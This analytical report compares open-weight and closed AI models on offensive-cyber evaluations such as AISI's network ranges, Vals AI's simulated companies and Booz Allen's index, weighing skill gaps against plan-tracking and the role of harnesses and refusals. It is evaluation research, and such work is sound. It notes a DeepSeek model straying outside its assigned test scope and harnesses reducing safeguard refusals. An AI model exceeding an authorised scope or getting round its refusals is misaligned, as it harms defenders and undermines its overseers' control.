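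Ten runs cannot rule out a success rate of 1%, because a model with that rate would fail all ten about 90% of the time. DeepSeek V4-Pro's true rate may be far below 1%, since it did worse than Sonnet 4.5 on average and the hardest steps come last. But AISI's test was too small to show that the cheapest model is the worse bargain. Settling this would take several hundred runs, and 300 would cost less than $360 at $1.19 each.

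### A missing skill or a lost plan

GLM-5.2's record fits both of AISI's possible explanations for a stall, a missing skill and a failure to sustain the plan. The model got through the early steps as fast as any other and then stopped making progress, as it would if it met one step it could not do. A model that was losing track would be more likely to fall behind Opus 4.6 gradually. However, an average of 11 steps could come from ten runs that all stopped at step 11, which would point to a missing skill, or from five that stopped at step 4 and five at step 18, which would not.

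The results on narrow tasks seem to support the other explanation. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at every level of difficulty when AISI tested skills separately, but it completed about five fewer steps on the range. If the two models have the same skills, the difference must come from how well they sustain a long attack.

This argument is weakest in assuming that the narrow tasks test the skills the range requires. AISI's list of skills for those tasks doesn't include stealing passwords or moving between machines, both of which "The Last Ones" requires. GLM-5.2 could be worse than Opus 4.6 at those skills. Models with equal averages can also have different strengths. AISI has found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30% of tasks even when they do better overall, and two models from different companies probably differ at least as much.

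Closed models provide better evidence that skill is not the whole explanation. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest narrow tasks, which each take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Yet Mythos Preview failed to finish the range in 4 of 10 runs, and GPT-5.5 failed in 7 of 10. Both models finished it at least once, so a missing skill cannot explain their failures.

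Kimi K3's one finished run likewise shows that it can complete every step in "The Last Ones." The evidence is weaker than for the closed models, because a step that Kimi K3 can do only one time in ten would stop it almost as often as one it could not do at all.

If all 32 steps were equally hard and a single failure ended the run, as in the compounding-error calculation at the start of this report, Kimi K3, which averaged 17 steps, would have finished about 25% of the time. It finished 10%. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and should have finished about 22% of the time, but it never finished. The April version of Mythos Preview should have finished 46% and managed 30%. Each model had only ten runs, so no single shortfall means much. But all three fell short, so the later steps are probably harder than the early ones.

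We would expect this from AISI's estimates of expert hours, and it gives some support to the missing-skill explanation. But a model also has the longest record of earlier work when it reaches the late steps. A model that handles long records badly would fail there even if those steps were no harder.

After testing both open models, Irregular attributes the remaining gap between Kimi K3 and the best closed models mainly to reliability over long tasks, more than to basic security knowledge. It found that Kimi K3 kept track of the state of its attack, recovered from failed approaches and turned partial results into finished ones more consistently than GLM-5.2. Irregular judged this from how the models behaved during attacks, without an experiment that changed one factor at a time. AISI and Irregular had earlier given a similar explanation for why older models gained little from large budgets.

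Kimi K3's results complicate Irregular's explanation. The model finished a whole network attack once, but it never achieved code execution in ExploitBench, where each task involves a single program. If task length were its main weakness, one would expect the reverse. At least for this model, the skill a task requires seems to matter as much as its length.

### An experiment that could separate the two

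AISI could learn more by starting some runs partway through the attack. If GLM-5.2 usually got stuck at step 12, for example, AISI could start some runs just before that step and give the model short, accurate notes on what an attacker would have found by then. It could start others with step 12 already done and its results added to the notes.

| Starting point | If the model lacks the skill for step 12 | If the model loses track over long attacks |
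|---|---|---|
| Just before step 12, with short notes | gets stuck at step 12 again | usually passes step 12 |
| Just after step 12, with short notes | goes well beyond step 12 | goes further, then stalls after about as much work as before |

A third set of runs could start after step 12 with the full record of the model's own earlier work instead of the short notes. If these runs did much worse than those with short notes, the length of the record would be the cause. Running Opus 4.6 from the same points would show whether the steps after 12 are hard for every model.

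The notes are the hardest part to get right, because a person who summarizes the first 11 steps well has already done some of the model's planning by deciding which findings matter. The model might then pass step 12 because the summary pointed to the right machine. AISI could reduce this problem by using notes the model wrote during a standard run.

AISI would also need about 40 runs from each starting point, rather than ten, to tell a 30% success rate from a 60% one with reasonable confidence. Four sets of 40 runs, including a standard set from the beginning, would cost about $7,400 for GLM-5.2 and $13,600 for Opus 4.6 at advertised prices. The actual cost would be lower because most runs would start partway through.

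Meta came close to this design when it tested Code World Model on practice machines and gave the model the correct result after each failed step. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent test of GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 on a full network.

AISI plans to vary the starting point on its newest range, Zero Energy. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, the next version will have one starting position outside the network and one inside, so that AISI can separate what a model can do to gain access from what it can do afterwards. If AISI ran open models from both positions, it could see whether they fail at getting in or at what follows, though two positions would not be enough to isolate a single blocking step.

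## Company networks where open models nearly match closed ones

In autumn 2026 Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, built two simulated corporate networks and found a much smaller gap between open and closed models than AISI had found on "The Last Ones". A DeepSeek model that anyone can download completed 73% of the objectives on average. GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only to approved customers, did best, at about 81%. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with the DeepSeek model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.

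If an open model can attack a whole network almost as well as a restricted one, the gap between open and restricted models may not be widest on long attacks.

### Two simulated companies

On one network, models had to break into a company through its public website. On the harder one, they had to compromise one company and use that access to reach another. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian summary of a report in WIRED, gives separate scores only for the two-company attack. In that attack, GPT-6 Sol Daybreak completed 27 of 31 objectives (87%) and DeepSeek completed 21 (68%).

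If the averages weight the two networks equally, GPT-6 Sol Daybreak must have completed about 75% of the objectives on the single-company network and DeepSeek about 78%. DeepSeek was therefore slightly ahead on the easier network but 19 points behind on the harder one, which produces the eight-point average gap.

The claim predicts this pattern, but two networks cannot show whether length or difficulty caused it. One failure by DeepSeek could also account for the whole difference of six if later objectives depended on earlier ones.

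The attempts were probably long. In Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), a separate public benchmark, GPT-6 Sol cost $1.34 for every 3.5 million tokens. At that rate, $17 to $46 would buy roughly 45 to 120 million tokens. By comparison, AISI's limit on "The Last Ones" is 100 million. The estimate is rough because providers charge less for text that a model rereads, and Daybreak customers may pay different prices. Still, DeepSeek is unlikely to have done well only because the networks were short puzzles.

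Refusals are also an unlikely explanation. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives vetted security teams access with fewer restrictions than ordinary customers have, so its filters should have interfered less.

GPT-6 Sol Daybreak may not have been OpenAI's best hacking model, which is a better reason for caution. In the previous generation, OpenAI used the name Daybreak Blue for its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Daybreak Red for the specially trained GPT-5.6-Cyber, which did better at finding new flaws and judging their severity. "GPT-6 Sol Daybreak" sounds like the successor to the general model, although The Geek, a Russian technology site, calls it OpenAI's most advanced model for cyber tasks, and t3n's *Hacking-Skills* (2026) calls it the company's most capable known model. On 5 November, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber for selected Daybreak Red customers, so DeepSeek may have come close to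 OpenAI's second-best option.

The press accounts do not give the DeepSeek version, the harness, the time limit or the number of runs. The Geek describes the models as carrying out multi-stage instructions. If those instructions named the stages, Vals AI had done some of the planning that long attacks are supposed to test.

DeepSeek's low price could make up for some of its weakness, since fifteen attempts at $3 each cost about as much as one $46 attempt by GPT-6 Sol. But repeated attempts help only if DeepSeek sometimes completes the entire attack, and the number of objectives a model completes does not show how often it does so.

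According to The Geek, Nikil Ravi, a researcher at Vals AI, concludes that downloadable models are starting to catch up with the best trusted-access ones. Rayan Krishnan, who runs the company, thinks the low price of open models benefits defenders by giving them a strong incentive to test their own systems with them. The Geek adds that limiting access to closed models may work less well than their developers expected.

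### Cheap open models in a public table

CyberBench has much more detail, but Vals AI excludes network intrusion from it. In its 60 crash tasks, a model must find a flaw in an open-source program, with no description of the flaw, and build a file that crashes the program. In its 56 repair tasks, the model gets the crashing file and must patch the flaw without breaking anything. Most of the flaws are memory errors. The table shows a selection of the 48 models in the 5 November version.

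| Model | Access | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | closed | 78.0% | $1.34 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | closed | 77.9% | $5.11 |
| GPT-6 Luna | closed | 76.3% | $0.13 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | open | 75.4% | $0.05 |
| Kimi K3 | open | 75.2% | $2.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (CVP) | closed | 74.6% | $4.17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | open | 73.7% | $0.11 |
| GLM-5.3 | open | 72.1% | $2.69 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | closed | 70.4% | $4.01 |
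| Qwen3.8 27B | open, small | 67.8% | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | 55.4% | $2.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | closed | 41.1% | $1.84 |

Xiaomi's open model MiMo V2.6 Flash scored within three points of Gemini 4 Argon at a hundredth of the cost. But another open model, GLM-5.3, cost twice as much per task as the closed GPT-6 Sol and scored lower.

Vals AI counts a refusal as a failure, which explains some of the odd rankings. Opus 5.5 scored 55.4% in the version ordinary customers get and 74.6% in the setup marked "CVP", presumably Anthropic's verification programme for security professionals. That 19-point difference is several times the gap between the best open models and GPT-6 Sol.

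GPT-6 Astra's low score also looks like the result of blocked requests. The overall scores fit an average in which crash tasks and repair tasks each count for half. Astra's 41.07% is half of 46 out of 56, which is what a model would score if it passed 46 repair tasks and no crash tasks. Similarly, GPT-6.1 Sol's 39.29% is half of 44 out of 56, and Gemini 3.7 Flash's 43.75% is half of 49 out of 56. Other combinations would give the same totals, but it would be odd for three strong models to land on these numbers by chance. Most likely they were good at repairing flaws, but their developers' filters stopped them from building files that trigger crashes.

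Refusals do not explain why the open models were so close to GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, which evidently attempted both kinds of task. The benchmark may be the cause, since twenty models scored between 72% and 81%, including some that their developers sell as small and cheap. With 116 tasks, chance can move a score near 75% by about eight points either way, though comparisons on identical tasks are somewhat more precise. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.3%, while Daybreak Blue, which seems to be the same model under the name OpenAI used when offering it to security teams, scored 73.0%.

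CyberBench is close to saturated in practice, even though no model scores near 100%. It still separates strong models from weak ones, but it probably cannot rank the top twenty. The result for Qwen3.8 27B is more informative because the model fits on one workstation processor and still came within about ten points of GPT-6 Sol on short tasks with real software.

### Ten private targets

*Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Noah Lebovic, 2026) avoids the problem of published answers by using flaws that Lebovic's own team found and did not publish. Its ten penetration-testing scenarios (simulated break-ins like those companies commission to check their defences) include an online shop, a camera, a personnel system and an account takeover at a major American bank. To get full marks, a model must find and exploit the flaw unaided. It gets either 5 million or 25 million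 tokens per scenario.

GLM-5.1, the best open model in Lebovic's April test, outperformed Opus 4.6 but trailed the newest closed models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. It was released a few weeks before the test, about two months after Opus 4.6. AISI later found that its successor, GLM-5.2, matched Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks but trailed it on "The Last Ones", so Lebovic's scenarios seem to suit open models better than AISI's tests do.

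Some critics of Chinese developers argue that a model trained on another model's outputs appears to match the original only on selected benchmarks. Lebovic wrote his post partly in reply to a White House memorandum that made this argument. His private scenarios are a reasonable test of it because developers cannot have tuned their models for them. He found that the argument had been right a few months earlier, when the large Qwen 3.5 did well on public benchmarks and very badly on his scenarios, but that it no longer held consistently by April.

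Small models improved even more sharply. The previous generation of small Qwen models could not complete the evaluation, but Qwen 3.6 35B, which runs on a laptop in compressed form, beat Opus 4.6 in some scenarios. Lebovic warns that it is not a general replacement for Opus.

Four days later, Lebovic's *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities* (2026) added DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model was weaker than GLM-5.1 overall but approached the targets differently, so it did well on some where GLM-5.1 did badly. When he took the better of the two models' results on each scenario, the pair matched Opus 4.7 at its highest reasoning setting.

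Taking the better of two results gives the pair twice as many tokens and two chances to succeed. A single model that solves a scenario half the time would solve it 75% of the time if it were run twice and the better result kept. Lebovic compares the pair only with single models, but the right control would be two runs of GLM-5.1. Without that control, it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the two models' different approaches, though other tests have also found that different models solve different tasks.

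He defends the larger budget on the grounds that money usually limits real users before tokens do. A full pass through the scenarios cost $3.57 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $129.24 with Opus 4.7, or 36 times as much. The pair's total also includes the cost of GLM-5.1, but adding DeepSeek costs almost nothing. His argument is fair for an attacker choosing what to run, but it is weaker as evidence that the models are equally capable, because Opus 4.7 might also have improved with a second run.

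The method also works only when the targets are separate. An attacker with ten targets can run both models on each and keep whatever succeeds. In a 32-step attack, two models that stall at different steps would both fail unless one could continue the other's work. Lebovic did not test this.

Open models did even better in a November test, though the setup was easier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the Israeli company A Security generated new web applications, each with 14 planted flaws and defences such as firewalls and limits on repeated requests. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run and GLM-5.3 found 86%, a difference of one flaw. None of the five closed models did better. DeepSeek cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw and the closed models cost between $9.54 and $31.85, not counting the cost of discovering the leads.

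In that test, A Security's own four-agent system gave every model the same 100 leads to follow, so the models did not have to decide where to look. DeepSeek strayed outside its assigned lead on at least 4.5% of leads, compared with under 2.5% for the other models. Straying matters little to an attacker, but it is a risk for a defender who has permission to test only certain machines. It also resembles the trouble with staying on task that supposedly hurts open models in long attacks, but DeepSeek still found the most flaws in this test.

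### Comparing the designs

| | The Last Ones | Vals AI's two-company network | Lebovic's scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extent | 32 steps, about 20 machines | 31 objectives, two companies | ten separate targets |
| Tokens per attempt | up to 100 million | perhaps 45 to 120 million for GPT-6 Sol | 5 or 25 million |
| Main score | average steps and finished runs | share of objectives | marks per target, full marks for a working exploit |
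| Open against closed | Kimi K3 17 steps, US leaders 28.5 | DeepSeek 21, GPT-6 Sol Daybreak 27 | GLM-5.1 behind Opus 4.7, a pair of open models level with it |

Lebovic's results are the easiest to reconcile with AISI's. His larger budget was 25 million tokens, and no model has finished "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million. Each of his scenarios also ends once the model has exploited the flaw. They therefore test breaking in, where open models could be close behind without contradicting the claim.

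The result on Vals AI's two-company attack is harder to explain by length, because the attack has about as many objectives as "The Last Ones" has steps. Scoring accounts for part of the difference. GLM-5.2 is an extreme case. In Irregular's tests, it often completed early stages but never a whole scenario, which earns partial credit but scores zero for finished attacks.

A simple calculation shows the same effect in Vals AI's figures. Suppose the 31 objectives come in sequence and are equally hard, and the first failure ends the attempt. A model that averages 27 objectives would then finish the attack about 76% of the time, and one that averages 21 would finish about 45% of the time. The two models differ by 19 percentage points in objectives completed but by 31 points in attacks finished. These assumptions are crude, and they predict more finished runs on "The Last Ones" than AISI saw, but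 the gap in finished attacks matters more to an attacker who needs the final objective.

Partial credit cannot be the whole explanation, however. Under the same scoring, Kimi K3's 17 steps on "The Last Ones" would earn 53% and the US leaders' 28.5 steps would earn 89%, a gap of 36 points. The leading closed models did about equally well on the two networks, but the open model did much better on Vals AI's. One possible reason is that open models had improved. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July, Vals AI reported its results in the autumn, and open models were catching up fast enough for a few months to matter.

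The route through the network could also matter. "The Last Ones" has a mostly fixed path, so a model that cannot do one step gets no credit for later steps. If Vals AI's networks let a model that got stuck work on other objectives, lacking one skill would make it fail one objective instead of ten. Clear instructions about the stages would also help a weaker planner. Either feature would narrow the gap even if the open model were no better at hacking.

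The gap can be much wider when only finished attacks count. In Irregular's scenarios, GLM-5.3 refused none of the tasks but finished far fewer scenarios than GPT-6 Astra, and it never finished most of them. It still had many of the skills that a network attack needs. According to The Straits Times, it reached protected services, set up alternative connections to move through the networks and coordinated work across several machines.

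Irregular's results are only loosely comparable with Vals AI's, because Irregular tested a different open model and compared it with Astra, which may be stronger than GPT-6 Sol Daybreak. Knowing how many of each model's attempts completed all 31 of Vals AI's objectives would allow a much closer comparison.

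## A hardened network that the newest closed models broke

By the middle of 2026, the best closed models finished "The Last Ones" in six or seven runs out of ten, so it could no longer show clearly how far ahead they were. AISI had been building harder ranges, and on 1 December it reported the first results from the hardest, called Zero Energy. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into the network in every run that finished. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, had been among the strongest models on "The Last Ones" but failed on Zero Energy every time.

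AISI tested only those three models, none of them open-weight. Zero Energy still matters for the comparison because it shows how much the measured gap between two models depends on the test.

### Inside the range

Zero Energy simulates the computers of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* reports that the network has separate administrative domains for corporate work, system management and research, so an attacker who controls the office computers does not automatically control the research systems. The defences include endpoint protection (software that blocks malicious programs on individual machines) and a dedicated workstation for the most powerful accounts.

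Unlike "The Last Ones", Zero Energy has no planted route, and the experts involved had not found a complete one, according to TecnoAndroid's *GPT 6.2 Astra buca una rete protetta in 5 ore*. Each model started with no login or internet access and was told only to obtain an administrator's credential for the research domain, not how to do it. It could not have memorised a solution, because nobody had written one.

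Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI considers the range significantly harder than "The Last Ones" but cannot quantify the difference. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had also predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

AISI had underestimated the models before. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks frontier models could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

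### The results

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. GPT-6.2 Astra solved all 12 of its runs, so its true success rate on this network is probably above 78%, since a model with that rate would solve all 12 only about 5% of the time. No model had come close to that reliability on the easier range when AISI reported on it in May.

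Most headlines reported GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its slowest took nearly 59 hours. The cost is an estimate based on OpenAI's prices on 17 November, and it leaves out the computers that hosted the network and the system that monitored the models. Some coverage contrasted the five hours with the five months AISI took to build the range, but Thesis9 points out that this compares building a test with passing it. Nobody has timed human attackers on Zero Energy.

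The median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million AISI allowed on "The Last Ones", so length alone doesn't explain why the new range is harder, at least for that model. GPT-6 Astra probably needed more tokens. If its tokens cost the same, $429 would buy about 187 million. Hard tasks take weaker models longer because they need more failed experiments to find a way in, which also leaves them more earlier work to keep track of.

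GPT-5.6 Sol's result of zero successes is therefore less certain than it looks. AISI acknowledges that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Time limits can make a large difference. If AISI had stopped every run at 42 hours, GPT-6 Astra would have lost six of its 11 successes and appeared to solve the range about half the time.

### Original research by the models

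The two Astra models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and combined what they learned on different systems. They also built tools and repaired broken ones. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges, and it suggests these models may be better than their predecessors at solving problems by themselves.

Some of the novelty comes from the test, however. A model can solve a range with a planted route by recognising a known kind of weakness, so one that could do original research might never need to do any. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on the same network is better evidence that the models themselves have changed.

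GLM-5.2 also showed some of this behaviour in the open-ended research that Irregular assigned it, though it solved nothing. The Astra models may differ from it more in how often their experiments produce useful results than in whether they experiment.

Long attacks can fail because a model lacks a skill or loses track of its plan, and Zero Energy tests for both. A model has to invent a technique that works on a hardened system and remember what it learned on one machine while attacking another. GPT-5.6 Sol had already kept track of a plan over tens of millions of tokens on "The Last Ones", so it seems more likely that it failed on Zero Energy because of weaker research ability.

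AISI also says that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical", the top level for hacking ability in the company's safety framework. One criterion for that level is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI had said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published in August, that it could not rule out that level for Astra after its own tests. AISI's result is useful support because AISI is an outside evaluator and OpenAI did not build the network.

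### What made the attack easier

AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards off, as it did when comparing closed models with Kimi K3, so the results don't show what the public can do with them. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter restrictions on higher-risk cyber work and extra vetting for customers who want broader access.

A configuration error also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They still had no login, but AISI says they effectively started from assumed compromise, as though an attacker already had a foothold. The result is therefore much stronger evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of whether they can get into one. The error hardly affects the comparison with "The Last Ones", where AISI deliberately gives the model a foothold. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still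 failed.

The lack of human defenders probably matters more. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team to investigate alarms or cut off compromised machines. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run lasted 15 hours and involved much trial and error, which would give a competent team time and evidence to work with. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, told organisations the test provides no evidence that a model could evade such a team.

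AISI also weakened the Windows systems slightly by turning off Credential Guard, a feature that isolates stored login secrets, because it did not work well on the simulated hardware. This could have helped the models, since the test's goal was to obtain a credential. The machines' software updates also dated from before September 2026, so the models could have benefited from flaws that Microsoft and others have since fixed. Help Net Security reports these limits from AISI's technical report but does not estimate how much they helped the models.

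The test also had a narrow goal. It ended when the model recovered the credential, and AISI did not measure whether the model could go on to steal data, keep its access or do damage.

The range is also small, with no cloud services or real users, so it gives an attacker fewer ways in than most companies do, but less to search. Haigh thinks it may be more secure than many real corporate networks, and that the newest models could perhaps compromise some share of British corporate networks by themselves. AISI calls its results a floor because a better harness, a larger budget or a person steering the model could all improve them.

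### The same two models, very different gaps

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra have also taken Irregular's private tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives their scores on CyScenarioBench and on FrontierCyber, a suite in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% | 49 |
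| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% | 15 |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% | 22 |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 32 |
| Zero Energy | 0% | 100% | 100 |

The gap between the same two models ranges from zero to 100 percentage points, depending on the test. Part of this variation comes from how success rates work. Suppose a stronger model's odds of success (its successes per failure) are always 20 times a weaker model's. On a test that the weaker model passes 95% of the time, the stronger one passes 99.7%, a gap of about five points. If the weaker model passes half the time, the stronger one passes 95%, and the gap is 45 points. On a test so hard that the weaker model passes once in a thousand tries, the stronger one passes 2% of the time, a gap of about two points.

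A test that is too hard, like one that is too easy, can therefore hide a real difference between models. Neither model solves any of FrontierCyber's Elite challenges, so those challenges cannot show which is more capable.

Difficulty isn't a single scale, though. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well on Irregular's Hard challenges as on its Easy ones, and the gap between the models was widest on the Easy ones. The gap on Zero Energy is also larger than this arithmetic can explain. On CyScenarioBench, GPT-6 Astra's odds of success were about four times GPT-5.6 Sol's. Suppose the same ratio applied on Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra's true success rate there was only 76%, the lowest rate reasonably consistent with its 11 successes in 11 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol would then succeed about 45% of the time and fail all five attempts only about 5% of the time.

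Zero Energy must therefore depend heavily on something that GPT-5.6 Sol lacks, most likely the ability to work out a new attack. AISI and Irregular used different budgets and harnesses, which could explain some of the difference but probably not most of it.

### What a new range does to a lag

Kimi K3 finished "The Last Ones" once, a little over three months after the first closed model did. That delay was measured on one network with a planted route, and there is no good reason to expect the same delay on a network without one. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never succeeded on Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded every time. An open model exactly as good as GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore be about two months behind the frontier but still unable to complete Zero Energy.

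The open-weight models of the summer would probably also have failed. Kimi K3 trailed the leading US models on "The Last Ones", and GLM-5.3 scored more than 20 points below GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench. But this prediction is based on other tests, and it is less certain for the open models of the autumn, because the DeepSeek model came close to GPT-6 Sol Daybreak on Vals AI's networks. AISI has not run GPT-6 Sol on Zero Energy either.

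Even if AISI tested an open model, a failure would be hard to interpret. On a pass-or-fail objective, a model that almost reached the research domain gets the same zero as one that never left its starting point. By contrast, "The Last Ones" has 32 checkpoints, so a model that stalls at step 11 can be compared with one that stalls at step 17. Credit for each domain a model enters would make a failed run more informative.

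Haigh expects open models with hacking ability comparable to Astra's during 2027. He bases this on AISI's finding that open-weight releases trail the frontier by four to six months. Counting from GPT-6.2 Astra's launch in mid-November, that would mean between mid-March and mid-May. The forecast assumes that a delay measured on older tests will also apply to original research against a hardened network. Exploit development offers a mixed precedent. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench within about five months but still trailed the newest closed models.

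AISI expects to run frontier models from other developers on Zero Energy, but it has not said whether those will include open-weight models. It is also correcting the configuration error. An open model tested only on the corrected version would face a different task from the one the Astra models solved, so AISI would have to rerun the closed models to measure how far open models lag behind them.

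## Attack software that keeps a model on task

AISI calls its Zero Energy results a lower bound, partly because a better harness could improve them. If open and small models fail long attacks mainly because they lose track of the plan, a harness that keeps track of it for them should help them more than it helps frontier models, which lose track less often.

### What retries can fix

How much a harness helps depends on why the model fails. Imagine two models that each finish a 32-step attack about 10% of the time when a single failure ends the attempt. The first succeeds 93% of the time at every step. The second succeeds 99.9% of the time at 31 of the steps but only 10% of the time at the remaining one. A harness that notices each failure and makes the model try again greatly helps the first model but helps the second much less.

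| Tries allowed at each step | Unreliable model finishes | Model with one weak step finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 85% | 19% |
| 5 | over 99% | 41% |

The last column assumes that every try is an independent chance to succeed, which overstates the chances of a model that lacks the skill. A large gain from notes and retries therefore suggests that a model had the skills but was making occasional mistakes or losing track, while a small gain suggests that it lacked a skill.

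This reasoning fails if the harness supplies skills that the model lacks. Suppose an expert writes a program that performs the weak step correctly whenever the model calls it. The model with the weak step would then finish about 97% of the time, although its memory and persistence are no better than before. A harness result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the harness did.

### The Cyber Weapon Index

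Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) makes the boldest recent claim about harnesses and introduces a ranking called the Cyber Weapon Index. Booz Allen, an American consulting firm that works for the US government and sells cyber defence products, tested 18 models, nine American and nine Chinese.

Half of a model's index score measures intrusion into a company network that runs on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. Booz Allen divides the attack into seven stages: scouting the network, getting in, establishing a foothold, obtaining login details, gaining higher privileges, moving to other machines and taking administrator control of the whole network. The model earns points for how far it gets in runs that start with either a stolen employee login or nothing. The firm used network traffic and security logs to determine what each model had achieved,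 and ignored the model's own claims.

The other half measures whether the model can find flaws in two compiled programs without seeing the source code. One is a small program with a planted flaw, and the other is a large software library in real use, with a genuine flaw that nobody had reported. The index is the average of the two halves.

The firm gave each model an attacking machine and let it issue one command at a time, with no menu of tools and no supporting software, to test what the model could do by itself. The table shows nine of the 18 models.

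| Model | Access | Intrusion | Flaw finding | Index | Furthest stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | closed | 86 | 74 | 80 | control of the network |
| Grok 4.5 | closed | 55 | 43 | 49 | control of the network |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | 53 | 39 | 46 | moving to other machines |
| Kimi K3 | open | 38 | 38 | 38 | moving to other machines |
| GLM-5.2 | open | 47 | 27 | 37 | control of the network |
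| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | 50 | 22 | 36 | obtaining login details |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open | 34 | 13 | 23 | moving to other machines |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | closed | 27 | 0 | 13 | getting in |
| Qwen3.6 35B | open, small | 19 | 0 | 9 | getting in |

Four models, including GLM-5.2, took control of the network at least once, but only Mythos did it without a stolen login. GLM-5.2 got further than Kimi K3, although Kimi K3 ranked higher on AISI's "The Last Ones". The two evaluators used different networks, which could explain the reversal. Chance could also explain it, because Booz Allen does not say how many times it repeated each test.

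The flaw-finding scores are harder to trust. The firm reports that models of every origin scored near the maximum on the planted flaw, yet eight of the 18 have a flaw-finding score of zero. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* also points out that the firm reports zeros for all nine frontier models tested on the genuine flaw, but in the same paragraph reports that Anthropic's frontier models identified it. The intrusion scores are the better guide to how models handle a long attack.

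### Claude Sonnet 5 with a harness

Booz Allen then paired Claude Sonnet with an attack harness and found that the combination rivalled Mythos. Sonnet 5, the only Sonnet model in the ranking, had come 15th of 18 without the harness. The firm concludes that a harness can matter at least as much as the model.

The report does not give the combination's score or the number of runs, or identify the network attacked. The harness more likely closed the 59-point gap between the two models' intrusion scores than the 67-point gap between their index scores of 80 and 13, as The Next Web describes it, since the firm discusses the harness as a way to sustain an intrusion. Half of the index is flaw finding, where Sonnet 5 scored 0 and Mythos 74. If the harness had raised Sonnet 5's intrusion score to 86, matching Mythos, and left its flaw finding unchanged, its index score would have been 43, still below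 Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

That would still be a very large effect. Without the harness, Sonnet 5 never got past the second of the seven stages. It may have had the skills for the later stages but kept losing track of the task, as the claim about persistence suggests. Or the harness's tools could have done the difficult parts for it.

Refusals could also explain much of the gain. Booz Allen found that the same model may refuse an attack in one setting and carry it out in another. In one test, OpenAI's cyber-tuned model performed a task that its general model refused. If Sonnet 5 got into the network and then refused to continue, its score of 27 reflected its safeguards, and the harness reduced refusals without improving its hacking ability. The firm does not say whether Sonnet 5 refused anything.

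The comparison also lacks a test of Mythos with the same harness, so there is no way to tell whether the harness helped the weaker model more or would have helped both. Mythos had little room to improve on this network, though, because it already took control in every run that began with a stolen login.

Booz Allen says it does not know how far open-weight or Chinese models can get with an optimised harness, though it thinks its results "strongly suggest" that fully capable combinations already exist. It is extrapolating from one closed model. If refusals caused Sonnet 5's low score, the extrapolation is weak, because open models such as GLM-5.2 refuse little and so would gain little from a change of setting.

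Booz Allen has a commercial interest here too. It announced the report on 2 September and launched Vellox Labs Guile, a product for disrupting autonomous attacks, at the same time (Booz Allen, 2026). The report recommends deceiving and confusing AI attackers, based on the firm's own tests, in which such methods cut attackers' success by more than 95%. According to The Next Web, nobody has independently verified that figure.

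### Later rankings

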